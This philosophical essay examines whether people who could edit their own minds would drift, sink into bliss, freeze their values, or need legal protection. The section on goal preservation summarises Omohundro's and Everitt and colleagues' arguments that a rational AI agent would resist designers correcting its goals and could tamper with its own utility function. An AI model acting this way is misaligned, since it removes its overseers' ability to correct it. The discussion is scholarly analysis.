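Gandhi knows what his pills do, but someone who edits an ability or a mood, like the parent who stops feeling fear, may change her values without meaning to.

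Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) discusses a larger case, a treatment that stops ageing. The philosopher Nicholas Agar predicts that people who no longer aged would develop an extreme fear of death that restricted their lives, presumably because an accident would take away so many more years. He also worries that they would lose their attachment to the people and causes they love now. Blackford thinks the prediction about fear is speculative. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for life extension, agrees with Agar's prediction and admits to being afraid of driving, but Blackford suspects that this fear is particular to de Grey. Blackford still thinks it likely that the desires and values of people who stopped ageing would change, in ways nobody can predict.

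Other philosophers have worried that very long lives would become unbearably dull. A person who could edit her own mind could easily cure her boredom, but doing so would also be a way to drift. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom suggests that people who had exhausted all possible art could slightly change what they find interesting. Someone who did this whenever she got bored might, after a million years, be fascinated by things that nobody today would call art.

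Testing would catch some accidents, but not those caused by combinations of edits that nobody has tried together. Thirty edits make 435 pairs, 4,060 sets of three, and about a billion combinations of any size. Testing every pair on a hundred volunteers would take 43,500 people. Even then the results would be hard to interpret. A volunteer whose values had shifted might report that she felt fine, so researchers would have to ask her family as well.

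Unlike the steps in Gandhi's bargain, accidental changes don't all push the same way. A hundred shifts of 1 percent in the same direction take someone the whole distance. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical result is about 10 percent of that distance, because the typical net change grows with the square root of the number of shifts. But accidents that affect how cautious Ruth is about editing would not cancel so easily. An edit that makes her less cautious will lead her to make more edits, and one that makes her more cautious will lead her to stop, possibly before she has undone the earlier ones. In a large population, the people who changed the most would tend to be those whose early accidents made them less cautious about editing.

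### Pleasure on demand

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala lists six constraints that he thinks keep people recognisably human. One is that nobody can simply rewrite their own desires. A lonely person today has to find company. If she could edit the loneliness away, she would no longer need to ring anyone, and editing would be faster and more certain to work. The same goes for ambition, curiosity and guilt, which get people to act because the discomfort lasts until they do, or at least until it fades by itself.

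Sotala admits that permanent satisfaction sounds unappealing now, but describes how someone could come to choose it. After a bad day, the person adjusts his brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then doesn't seem so bad, so he adjusts his brain again, and meanwhile he envies the people who are never unhappy. As in the Gandhi example, each change makes the next more acceptable, but the motive is relief instead of money.

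Sotala supports his general case with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, and kept moving some of the copies to fresh dishes. The strands no longer had to do anything except replicate, and the fastest copiers took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. The experiment illustrates well how competition removes whatever has stopped being useful, but it is poor evidence that people would sink into bliss, because a strand that stopped copying itself would have disappeared from the dish. Sotala's story of the bad day doesn't depend on the experiment and is stronger without it.

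Wireheading might also be far more attractive than the word suggests. Astral Codex Ten's review describes Bostrom's safe version as a walk in the woods at sunrise with the joy of a first child's birth and Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity, and perhaps a different mixture in the afternoon. The review treats this as the worst outcome in Bostrom's utopia, since anyone who found nothing better to do could fall back on it. Someone in Ruth's position, in the week after the funeral, would need little persuading to choose it.

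People could find it hard to stop wireheading even if they were always free to. Drug users often have reasons to stop, such as debts, illness and frightened relatives, and a safe technology would remove most of them. Ruth could set a time limit of a month, but somebody would then have to ask her whether she wants to continue. If they ask while she is in bliss, she will probably say yes. If they switch it off first, she will be deciding in an ordinary mood that now seems terrible by comparison. Astral Codex Ten raises a related puzzle about zones where people could climb mountains with no chance of rescue, and asks what should happen when a dying climber shouts that he regrets it. The wireheader's case is harder in one way, because she never expresses regret.

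Still, people who felt good all the time would not necessarily stop doing things. Ruth could raise all her moods by the same amount and keep the differences between them, so that a bad translation still bothered her more than a good one, though neither made her miserable. She would then have as much reason to act as before. Sotala's path leads to collapse only if people also flatten those differences, and he gives no reason why someone who wanted relief would have to do that. They might do it anyway if it were easier or felt slightly better.

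### How many people could stop taking part

Nobody seems to have estimated what share of a population would have to choose bliss before institutions failed. Simple arithmetic suggests that the share depends on how much each worker produces. Suppose wireheaders do no work but need as much as everyone else. If each worker can produce enough for two people, half the population could stop working before supplies ran short. If each worker produces only enough for one and a quarter people, the limit is a fifth. If machines do all the work, there is no such limit, and people could starve only if nobody remained who cared whether the machines kept running.

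Institutions that rely on particular people would fail earlier. Imagine hospitals that each employ twelve anaesthetists and need nine. If a random 10 percent of anaesthetists choose bliss and nobody can replace them, about one hospital in forty falls short. The share of hospitals falling short rises to about one in five if 20 percent choose bliss, and to about half if 30 percent do. Political procedures could also fail. If a constitution requires two-thirds of all adults to approve an amendment, nobody can amend it once more than a third of adults have lost interest in voting.

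The share of people who end up wireheading depends heavily on whether they ever stop. Suppose 2 percent of ordinary people start each year, and 1 percent of the whole population dies and is replaced by children who start out ordinary. If nobody stops, the share of wireheaders settles at two-thirds. If one wireheader in ten stops each year, it settles at about 15 percent, which a rich society could probably support. In a society without death, where nobody stops, even a tiny rate of entry eventually takes in everyone who is open to the idea. The argument for mass collapse therefore holds only if wireheading is both nearly permanent and popular, even though many people now say they would refuse it.

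### Choosing a change that alters the chooser

Ruth knows roughly what bliss would be like, but for some changes she wouldn't know even that. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it gives people knowledge they can get only by having it and also changes the standards by which they judge it. Agar's definition, as Blackford quotes it, concerns the second part. It describes a change that warrants a significant difference in how someone evaluates their experiences, beliefs or achievements. Having a child is the usual example. A woman who doesn't want children may correctly predict that she would be glad to have them afterwards, but it isn't clear why that should persuade her.

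The philosopher Richard Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about how to make decisions when your values may change, after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choose according to a weighted average of their values.

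This works fairly well for adoption, because a parent's values come from the experience of raising a child and nobody designs them. It is much less safe when people can choose their future values directly. Say Ruth is considering the edit that would end her love for her brother. Her present self scores it at −10 and her later self would score it at +8, so with equal weights the average is −1 and she refuses. But she could add a second edit that makes her later self delighted with the first, raising that self's score to +30. The average would then be +10, and she would go ahead. Anyone could justify any edit this way by also editing in enough enthusiasm for it. Pettigrew could give less weight to selves whose enthusiasm was manufactured, but he would then need a way to tell manufactured enthusiasm from the ordinary kind.

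Blackford thinks the problem is less alarming than it looks because people solve it all the time. They join the army, train as doctors, have sex for the first time or try to become experts on classical music, knowing that these things will change what they care about. Their present values usually include some openness to having different ones. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to become something she has seen other people be, while a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure and doesn't know what she is looking for.

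Blackford argues that radical enhancement is at present more like the adventure, and a risky one. It is "doubly unknown", since it would change people's values and nobody has yet been through it. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancement and pausing to take stock before going further. He adds that things would be different in a society where many people had already undergone radical enhancement and could act as guides. This addresses the first half of Paul's problem, since the second generation of self-modifiers would know far more than the first. It helps less with the second half, because if an edit makes everyone who has it approve of it, a newcomer would learn little more from the approval of a thousand guides than from that of one.

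Blackford's advice to take small steps also conflicts with the lesson of Gandhi's pills. Small steps are sensible for someone who fears the unknown, because she can stop when something goes wrong, but they are dangerous if each step also changes the standards she uses to decide whether something has gone wrong. The two can be reconciled if the people taking stock use the original standards, perhaps from a written record, or if they include some people who haven't changed. But the newly enhanced may reasonably ask why unchanged people should have a say.

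### Drift and growth

Anyone who tried to avoid drift by never changing their values would do badly in ordinary life. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people could not cope with an open-ended world without value change, because they keep meeting things they have never considered. She describes three kinds of change. People may replace a value, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally. They may add one, as when someone who has always valued courage comes to value compassion too. Or they may refine one, as when a person who thought honesty meant not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Most people would probably call all three growth, so they need a way to tell growth from drift.

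One test of a change in values is whether the person would have approved of it beforehand. Gandhi's change fails this test, but so does that of a slaveholder's son who, at fifteen, would have been horrified to learn that he would become an abolitionist. Blackford makes the same point about societies, noting that people's ancestors might well have prevented the decline of many sexual taboos if they had foreseen it.

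Approval afterwards is a weak test because it is too easy to get. Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to using such a test for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people's decisions. The objection is that a person may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed her values. Direct editing makes this problem much worse because it can change her values without any such experience.

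Even if both kinds of approval are required, Gandhi passes at every step. At 100 percent he approves of becoming the man at 95, and the man at 95 is glad he did. The same is true from 95 to 90, and so on down. Approval of each step doesn't add up to approval of the whole, so the test has to compare the end of the series with its beginning. But the abolitionist then fails again.

Philosophers often appeal instead to what a person would approve of if she knew all the facts and had thought about them clearly. This test works fairly well for the slaveholder's son, who at fifteen may have believed false things about the people his father owned. But someone has to decide what counts as thinking clearly, including how long the person reflects, in what mood, and which books she reads first. If Ruth decides using her present values, any mistake in them will affect the test. She could leave the decision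 to her improved self, but then she would already need to know which changes are improvements. That self's approval of the changes would also prove little, since a fanatic would approve of the changes that made him one.

It may help to look at how the change happened and set aside whether the result was good. We can ask whether the person chose the change, whether they could have stopped halfway, and whether the same method would have worked equally well to give them the opposite value. A man who comes to love chess by playing it for a year does well on these questions. A man whose employer edits in a love of overtime does badly, because the employer could as easily have edited in a hatred of it. People can use these questions without agreeing about chess. But love of a home town does badly on the third question, because the same process would have attached the person to any other town, and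 few people want to be rid of that love. Gandhi does well on the first two questions, because he chose every pill and could always have stopped.

Each of these tests is partly circular, because it relies on values that the person, or someone judging her, already has. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because people may have no alternative to choosing by their current values, a view Blackford finds plausible. That applies equally to someone who refuses every edit and someone who accepts them all. Ruth can improve her chances of choosing well by making changes she can undo, asking her sister what she has noticed, and comparing herself with who she was ten years ago as well as last spring. She will still sometimes turn down a change that would have made her better, without ever learning which one it was.

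## The case that people would protect their values and society would freeze

Someone who judges edits to her mind by her current values will refuse most edits to those values. Ruth loves her brother, and she knows that if she stopped, she would neglect his children. She cares about the children now, so she has a reason to keep loving him and to prevent anyone else from changing that. This tendency to resist changes to one's goals because they would defeat those goals is called goal preservation. If everyone had this tendency and exact control over their own minds, the danger might be too little change rather than too much.

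### Why an agent would guard its goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument about AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), claiming that almost any sufficiently advanced system would protect its utility function from modification. A system has an incentive to improve its own software because it will benefit for the rest of its existence. But if it changes its goals by mistake, it will act on the wrong goals for just as long. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them, which is worse by its original standard than doing nothing.

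Omohundro therefore expects a great deal of self-modification, but nearly all of it in abilities. The same reasoning suggests that Ruth would buy the Finnish and refuse the edit to her love. Omohundro also thinks prohibitions on self-modification would fail, because a machine designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code could build a second machine to run the changed code.

He allows three exceptions. First, a utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for every hour in which its stored utility function is zero. Second, an agent short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. Third, an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a desire to take revenge, even when doing so would harm it, and showing them this desire. He credits the third exception to Carl Shulman.

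Omohundro calls these odd cases, but the third might be common in a society whose members can inspect each other's minds. Ruth would gain by making herself unable to give in to blackmail if blackmailers could check that she had done it. Haggstrom (2020) likewise thinks that parts of the theory need careful scrutiny once an AI has to deal with other agents. Such an edit serves a person's old goals when they choose it, but it still makes them a different person.

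### Three ways to score a future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. A two-day example shows the difference.

On Monday Ruth can edit her values or leave them alone. On Tuesday she will either visit her brother's children or stay in bed. Her utility function is u₁ on Monday and u₂ on Tuesday, and each scores outcomes from 0 to 1. u₁ scores the visit 0.8 and the day in bed 0.1. If she leaves her values alone, u₂ is the same as u₁ and she visits the children. If she edits them, u₂ scores the visit 0.9 and the day in bed 1, so she stays in bed.

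- A hedonistic agent scores Tuesday by u₂, the function she will have when it comes.
- An ignorant agent scores Tuesday by u₁ but overlooks the effect of the edit on her behaviour, so she expects to make the visit either way.
- A realistic agent scores Tuesday by u₁ and foresees that the edited Ruth will stay in bed.

| Kind of agent | Her score for leaving her values alone | Her score for the edit | What she does |
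|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1.0 | Edits |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.1 | Leaves them alone |

By Monday's standard, the hedonistic agent gets 0.1, and so does the ignorant agent if she makes the edit. Only the realistic agent is sure of getting 0.8.

To value a longer future, the agent adds up its scores for all the steps, weighting them by 1, γ, γ² and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always reach this total by giving itself a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. They imagine a chess program that installs such a function through a bug in its text interface. It then has no reason to play well and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. They reserve the word wireheading for tampering with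 reward or evidence that comes from outside, but Ruth's contented day in bed comes close to wireheading in the usual sense.

They prove that if the realistic agent's first policy (its rule for choosing actions) is the best possible by u₁, every later policy it adopts will also be the best possible by u₁, at least in the situations that actually come up. They admit that saying such an agent does well by u₁ is nearly a tautology, since u₁ is what it maximises. The theorem is still useful because it shows that nobody has to punish such an agent for modifying itself. It can rewrite itself to run faster, for example, without doing worse by its original standard.

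Hibbard (2012) had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and he shows that it never finds one. A strictly better policy would have to do better after at least one possible next observation, but after every observation the agent already chooses the best available combination of action and future policy. Everitt and colleagues object that this shows only that one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that choose at random between equally good options.

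Both results assume that the outside world does not react to the self-modification itself. Hibbard's version of this assumption is that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. The proofs therefore don't cover deterrence or blackmail, where an agent edits itself so that others will see the change.

The realistic agent is also safe only by the standard of u₁, which may be bad. Everitt and colleagues note that it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its goals. If its designers meant its goals to change as it learned, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. A fifteen-year-old who was realistic in this sense would likewise try to keep the same values until she was fifty.

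People are probably a mixture of all three kinds. They are hedonistic when they take a drug because they will be glad they did, and ignorant when they move to a new city without asking how it will change them. So the theorem does not rule out collapse into pleasure or accidental drift, but it implies that people who avoided both would tend to freeze their values.

### How small errors can compound

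The theorem also assumes an agent that always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied an agent that only comes close. It starts with a plan whose expected total is at most a small amount ε below the best possible. If the agent cannot modify itself and makes equally small errors in every later situation, its shortfall never exceeds ε. If it can modify itself, the shortfall can grow to as much as ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, up to the maximum possible loss.

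The formula follows from discounting. A loss of size δ at step t counts as γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so an agent that overlooks losses of ε at the start can overlook a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. If γ is 0.9, the best possible total is 10, and the possible loss grows by about 11 percent with each step. If ε is 0.1, or 1 percent of that total, the possible loss reaches about 10 percent of the total after 22 steps and all of it after 44. If γ is 0.99 and ε is still 1 percent of the best possible total, a total loss takes about 458 steps, so a more patient agent stays safe for longer.

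The worst case they construct is a chain of versions, each of which chooses the next. Every version up to a certain date behaves perfectly, and every later one behaves as badly as possible. The first version accepts this plan because the bad period is too far away to affect the total much. Ruth might do the same if she planned three centuries of edits, checking the first ten years carefully and the last ten hardly at all. If she never edited herself, she would reach those last years with her old judgement and could give them her full attention. After the edits, the person who reaches them may no longer have the standards she would need to object.

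Mistaken beliefs are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent chooses perfectly but is slightly wrong about the world, what it should value or the right discount factor, it also loses something, but the possible loss doesn't grow over time. The agent keeps choosing what is best by its nearly correct standards, so it would reject any successor that did worse by them.

These are worst cases, and the three researchers say that such agents need not do this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it, whereas Ruth has a sister who could step in. An agent that really cares less about the distant future loses almost nothing by its own standards. The loss matters to someone who cares about later years as much as earlier ones and discounts them only because they are hard to plan for. Knowing that it makes errors might help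 the agent, but its reasoning about those errors would contain errors too.

The result counts against the idea that people who want to keep their values will succeed, and it gives some mathematical support to the fear that values will drift step by step. It also suggests that someone who wanted to hold the same values for ten thousand years could avoid this drift by making one edit that locked them in and then not editing again.

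### Faith that nothing can shake

The philosopher William MacAskill worries about that single edit in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). His essay describes a religious zealot who wants certainty and a party extremist who makes his loyalty permanent to show others how deep it is.

MacAskill thinks the practice might spread well beyond extremists, because communities might press their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views they regard as racist, communist or otherwise unacceptable. Such pressure could lead a whole group to go further than most of its members wanted. In a party of a hundred people, one member might be willing to make the edit unprompted, another once one person had, a third once two had, and so on. All hundred would then make the edit, although ninety-nine would not have done so alone. If the second member resigned before anyone made the edit, only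 the first would make it.

Values can also become permanent without any certainty. Someone could choose to want to obey a religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire. She could still change her mind, but whenever she considered it, she wouldn't want to. MacAskill regards such cases as central to lock-in. In many of the futures that concern him, the people in power could change their views and reshape society but never would.

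Even if people locked none of their values in place, their first few edits might determine the rest. If Ruth first makes herself more ambitious, she will choose her second edit as a more ambitious person, and she may end up very different from how she would have been if she had first made herself more patient.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. In a simplified case where the future will be either good or bad and the chances today are even, variance falls by a third if events by 2100 have moved the chances to about 79 to 21, in either direction. He thinks most of the fall will come from something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He offers the figure as his own view, without deriving it from a model. It covers all his routes to lock-in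 together, so it gives little indication of how much self-modification contributes.

### Freezing without a dictator

MacAskill thinks societies have changed for particular reasons, and that advanced technology could remove most of those reasons even if nobody ruled the world. Societies could then stop changing, although they always have changed and many people expect them to continue. He compares this to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball while it is moving but it always ends up in one slot.

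People die, for example, and their children don't fully share their values. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If people stopped dying, or could choose their children's values exactly, the morality of the time might last indefinitely. New inventions also upset the existing order, but they would stop once a society had discovered everything it could.

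Conquest has been another source of change, and it would stop if defence became much easier than attack. A star system might be so hard to capture that whoever settled it first could keep it forever. Many groups with different creeds could then live side by side for as long as they liked, none able to change another. This is probably the least certain step in the argument. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, and nobody knows whether the advantage in space would last.

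A freeze could also happen gradually. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure itself for another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks some group might already be able to reach it.

As with wireheading, the outcome depends on whether people die. Suppose that each year one in every 200 open-minded people makes their values permanent, and that nobody can undo this. If nobody dies, half the population has permanent values after about 138 years. If 1 percent of the population dies each year and is replaced by open-minded children, that share never rises above a third. A society could therefore avoid freezing even if a fair number of people made their values permanent, as long as those people were mortal and could not design their children.

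### Whether people would behave like this

The theorems concern agents with one consistent utility function, which people don't have. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to acquire one because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and use up her petrol. Rivals and markets create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies they can exploit now, but a mind that can inspect itself could look for all of them. People with full control over their minds might therefore become more like the agents in the theorems.

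But to become consistent, a person has to drop some of her desires, and goal preservation is little help in choosing which. In a comment on *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a reader called Roko observes that people like some of the values evolution gave them and would gladly lose others, such as being most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate. People who felt this way would change a good deal about themselves to protect the values they cared about more.

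People's desires about their desires can also conflict. Ruth admires her rival's discipline and wishes she wanted to work more, but she also wants to remain someone who would drop everything for a friend. On a Monday, when she has just lost a client, she feels the first wish more strongly, but by Friday evening the second is stronger. If she makes her values permanent on Monday, they will last for centuries, even though she would have chosen differently by Friday. She therefore has a good reason to wait. If people don't wait, a frozen society might preserve whatever its members happened to feel when the technology became available.

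Many people also want to be able to change their minds. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He prefers what he calls viatopia, a state of the world in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make the major decisions thoughtfully. Someone who shared this view could use goal preservation to protect it by refusing any edit that made her less willing to listen.

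For this to work, her goal from the start has to be to find out what is good and then do it. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent wants to stop learning because its later goals would compete with its present ones. An agent with her goal would have no such conflict, since what it learned would help it pursue that goal. Most people probably have some of this attitude, because they hope to become wiser and would be embarrassed to still hold every opinion they held at fifteen. But open-mindedness is at a disadvantage in the arithmetic above, since an open-minded person can always become a zealot and fix his values permanently.

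To support his expectation that people would try to control the future, MacAskill cites a series of historical purges, including the crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. The purges are good evidence that powerful people try to fix other people's beliefs in place, but weaker evidence that people would give up the ability to change their own. Marriage and monastic vows are closer to that, since people take them to bind themselves, but many societies have found ways to release people from them.

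### What would last in a frozen society

A frozen society would have stable values almost by definition. However, if people kept editing their abilities, their values might still drift through small errors, as Tětek and colleagues warn. Selection could also change the mix of values in the population unless something held each group's share of people or resources roughly constant. Secure borders might do this within settled territory.

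Its institutions would be less certain to last. Permanent approval of a constitution would make revolt unlikely, and MacAskill points out that a dictator who had designed his citizens to support him would not need to watch them. But other institutions need people who can be persuaded. Suppose two groups had fixed their values before anyone made an emulation, and their parliament then had to decide whether a person's copies should each have a vote. The groups' values might imply opposite answers, and debate would not bring them closer. They could still bargain if each also wanted something else. But if they had made themselves abhor compromise too, the question might stay open for as long as they lived, even if AI enforced the constitution and kept the parliament sitting.

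Whether a freeze would preserve what is valuable depends on which values people froze. If they loved music and friendship and could defend what they owned, those things would be safer than they have ever been, because nobody would edit out their love of them to win a client. A freeze would also preserve any serious moral mistake people were making. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill roughly estimates that people have at least an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but that the future would then be less than 10 percent as good as the best they could achieve. If he is right, an early freeze would probably make most of that shortfall permanent. Someone who thinks today's values are already about right has less reason to fear a freeze.

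## The case for a right to change one's own mind under ordinary law

Many liberals and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to exceed present human limits) want every adult to have a right to alter her mind or leave it alone. People who worry about ruinous races, drifting values or a permanent freeze may want a government to decide which changes are allowed, but these liberals and transhumanists think such a government would be more dangerous than the changes. They expect courts, schools, markets and social norms to handle most of the resulting trouble.

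### Morphological freedom

In *Morphological Freedom*, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2013) argues for a right to modify oneself as one wishes. He starts from the right to life and the right to seek happiness. People disagree about what would make them happy and how to get it, so they need freedom to try different things. That freedom is of little use to people whose bodies are controlled by someone else, so they also need a right to their own bodies. Someone whose happiness depends on changing her body then needs a right to change it. Sandberg extends this to the mind because thinking is something the brain does, so a government that prevents a change to the brain also prevents the states of mind that the change would have made possible.

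This is a negative right. If Sandberg wants green skin, others may not stop him, but they don't have to help him get it. They also may not turn him green against his will.

Some critics think this is too little. Sandberg discusses two of them in a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*. Gregor Wolbring objects that the most able people tend to set the standard of ability, and that a right merely to be left alone does nothing for those who fall behind it. Dale Carrico argues that people can't really consent without things like trustworthy information, healthcare and a guaranteed income. Sandberg sees this largely as the familiar disagreement between liberals and social democrats about resources. But Carrico's point matters a great deal for Ruth, who has to edit out her weekends or leave her trade. Nobody is forcing her in Sandberg's sense, but she could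 refuse much more easily if she had an income either way.

Sandberg's essay has a more serious gap. It deals with informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a special case, like mental illness, saying that every ethical theory has difficult borderline cases. That is reasonable in an essay mostly about bodies, but most fears about self-modification concern changes of motive. His argument easily covers Ruth's fluent Finnish but doesn't settle whether she may delete her love for her brother.

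The later chapter gives him more to work with. It draws on the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who distinguishes three ways to justify a right to enhancement, and each of them would put different limits on it:

- The right might rest on autonomy. Hopkins thinks a bare appeal to autonomy is weak, because it supports a right to stay drunk all day as much as a right to a better memory. If autonomy means governing oneself by reason, however, Sandberg concludes that the right doesn't cover changes that undermine autonomy.
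- It might rest on people's interests, such as health, friendship and knowledge. The right would then exclude changes that defeat those interests, which would nearly always include a permanent loss of intelligence.
- It might rest on human nature, if changing oneself is part of being human. People could then change almost anything except their openness to further change.

An edit that made Ruth permanently obedient to her employer would fail the first and third tests, as would one that made a zealot permanently certain of his beliefs. An edit that ended Ruth's love for her brother would pass both, because she could still reason and choose, but it might fail the second if family counts the same way friendship does. A defender of the right therefore has to say which justification she relies on. Autonomy is probably the easiest for a court to apply, since judges already assess whether patients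 can understand a decision. If judges also had to decide what was in Ruth's interests, they would come close to choosing her values for her.

### Cognitive liberty

The scholar Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire reached a similar position from American law, and in 2000 they began calling it cognitive liberty. In *Neuroethical Considerations*, Sententia (2004) states it as two rules. The first is that nobody should compel people to take psychoactive drugs or use technologies that act directly on the brain, as long as their behaviour does not endanger others. The second is that nobody should forbid people to use such drugs or technologies, or punish them for it, as long as they do not go on to harm others.

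Boire argues in *On Cognitive Liberty* that American judges have done much more to uphold the first rule than the second. In 1984 a federal appeals court heard the case of a man whose jailers had given him the antipsychotic Thorazine against his will while he awaited trial for murder. The court reasoned that if the constitution protects people from physical restraint, it must also protect them from the mental restraint such drugs can impose. It added that a right to communicate ideas implies some protection for the capacity to produce them.

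Boire thinks the same reasoning should protect an adult who chooses to take a mind-altering drug. He compares the 1970 federal list of seventeen banned hallucinogens to the Catholic Church's index of forbidden books, which the Church had abandoned four years earlier. He also argues that such bans are hard to overturn because people who have never experienced a forbidden state of mind don't know what they are missing.

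The comparison between drugs and books is limited because governments ban some drugs partly to prevent death and dependence, and those reasons would apply even if the drugs had no other effect on the mind. Boire's point about ignorance also applies to mental edits, since a person who has removed her capacity for grief may not know what she has lost.

Boire's idea of a free mind allows for influence from others. A conversation with a friend can change someone's life, and when he was writing, companies spent over $200 billion a year trying to make people want things. His cases range from ordinary advertisements to subliminal messages and a child put on Ritalin at a teacher's suggestion, and he says that whether each violates the right depends on how strictly one defines it. People who could install a desire directly would need a clearer line between acceptable influence and a violation of the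 right.

### Why ordinary institutions might be enough

People with very different minds already live under the same laws. In 1689 John Locke argued for religious toleration but excluded atheists, because he thought promises and oaths would not bind people who didn't believe in God. States later let atheists testify and make contracts, and commerce continued. Sententia argues that choosing or refusing to redesign one's own mind differs very little from following a religion, and that a democracy can benefit from mental diversity. Given Locke's mistake, we should be cautious about assuming that society depends on everyone having the same sort of mind. But the atheists he feared mostly stayed atheists, so he didn't have to consider witnesses who could change their beliefs just before testifying.

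Most laws deal with what people do, whatever their reasons. A law against neglecting children applies to a parent who has edited out her fear just as it applies to one who drinks. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, wants people to choose their own enhancements, with possible restrictions where their choices substantially affect others. He says that disgust at what someone has done to herself is not normally reason enough to stop her. Laws based on harm can also apply before anyone is hurt, as drunk-driving laws do, and a legislature could similarly make it an offence to take the hundredth murder pill in the Gandhi example.

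Bostrom expects people to need more wisdom than they have now, and suggests ways to get it that don't require anyone to control their choices. These include education, critical thinking, public debate and stronger international law. He also mentions information markets, where people bet on what will happen and the prices reflect what they expect. Ruth might look up a market on whether buyers of a certain mood edit will still see their friends five years later. She would learn more from this than from a market on whether they will be satisfied, since the edit itself might make them satisfied.

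Early users could help later ones too. Sandberg borrows John Stuart Mill's phrase "experiments in living" and suggests that people who modify themselves may owe others a record of the results. He also expects most people to leave much of themselves alone even if changes were free and safe, because they want to remain who they are. He cites a survey in which far fewer students said they would enhance their kindness than their memory.

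Some of these tools work badly against races like the one in which the translators lost their weekends, where no single edit harms anybody. Bostrom's exception for choices that affect other people could cover such races, but it would then cover almost any edit that makes someone a better competitor. The singleton he proposed a year later, with its taxes and subsidies, could still let people choose, but it is considerably stronger than ordinary law.

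### Why liberals fear a single standard more

Sandberg's main reason for leaving these decisions to individuals is that a central authority's mistakes affect everyone. Suppose a decision about an edit turns out badly one time in ten, whoever makes it. If a million people decide separately, about 100,000 of them will suffer, and the other 900,000 can learn from it. If a ministry decides once for all of them, there is a one-in-ten chance that everybody suffers; otherwise nobody does. The average number of victims is the same, but when the ministry is wrong, nobody is left unaffected to notice the mistake.

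The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If they all buy the same product or follow the same fashion, a free society could go wrong almost as uniformly as a planned one. Sandberg thinks this is unlikely where people value diversity, because some will always refuse what is popular. His argument seems plausible for tattoos, but less so for an edit that people need to keep their jobs.

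History supports his argument. Bostrom cites the eugenics movement and Soviet totalitarianism as reasons to distrust collective plans for making better people. Boire reports that between the 1920s and 1970, officials acting under the laws of at least 32 American states classed more than 60,000 people as eugenically unfit and sterilised many of them against their will. American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, and doctors tried to cure people of it with drugs, hypnosis and electric shocks. Officials with better tools would have changed people more thoroughly, and those people might have approved of the change afterwards.

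Sandberg thinks a ban on forced treatment would not be enough. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, some of whom have built their lives around their disability and don't want a cure. Even if the official cannot force them, he can publicly call them irresponsible and accuse them of wasting public funds. Sandberg therefore wants law and public morality to protect people's right to be different as well as their right to refuse treatment. He also thinks a right based only on fear of abuse would lose support as the technology became familiar. People who enjoy changing themselves would have their own reason to defend a broader right, and their support would help protect those who want no changes.

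### Many communities with open doors

An individual right to choose doesn't help people who want to live among others who have chosen similarly. Ruth might want a town where every translator takes weekends off. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described how such communities could work.

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it, but everyone in that world can do the same and leave. If you imagine a world where everyone serves you, its inhabitants will imagine better ones and go. He calls a world stable if none of its members can imagine another world that they would prefer and that would keep its own members. He argues that people in a stable world would get roughly what they contribute, since the others would prefer a world without anyone who took more.

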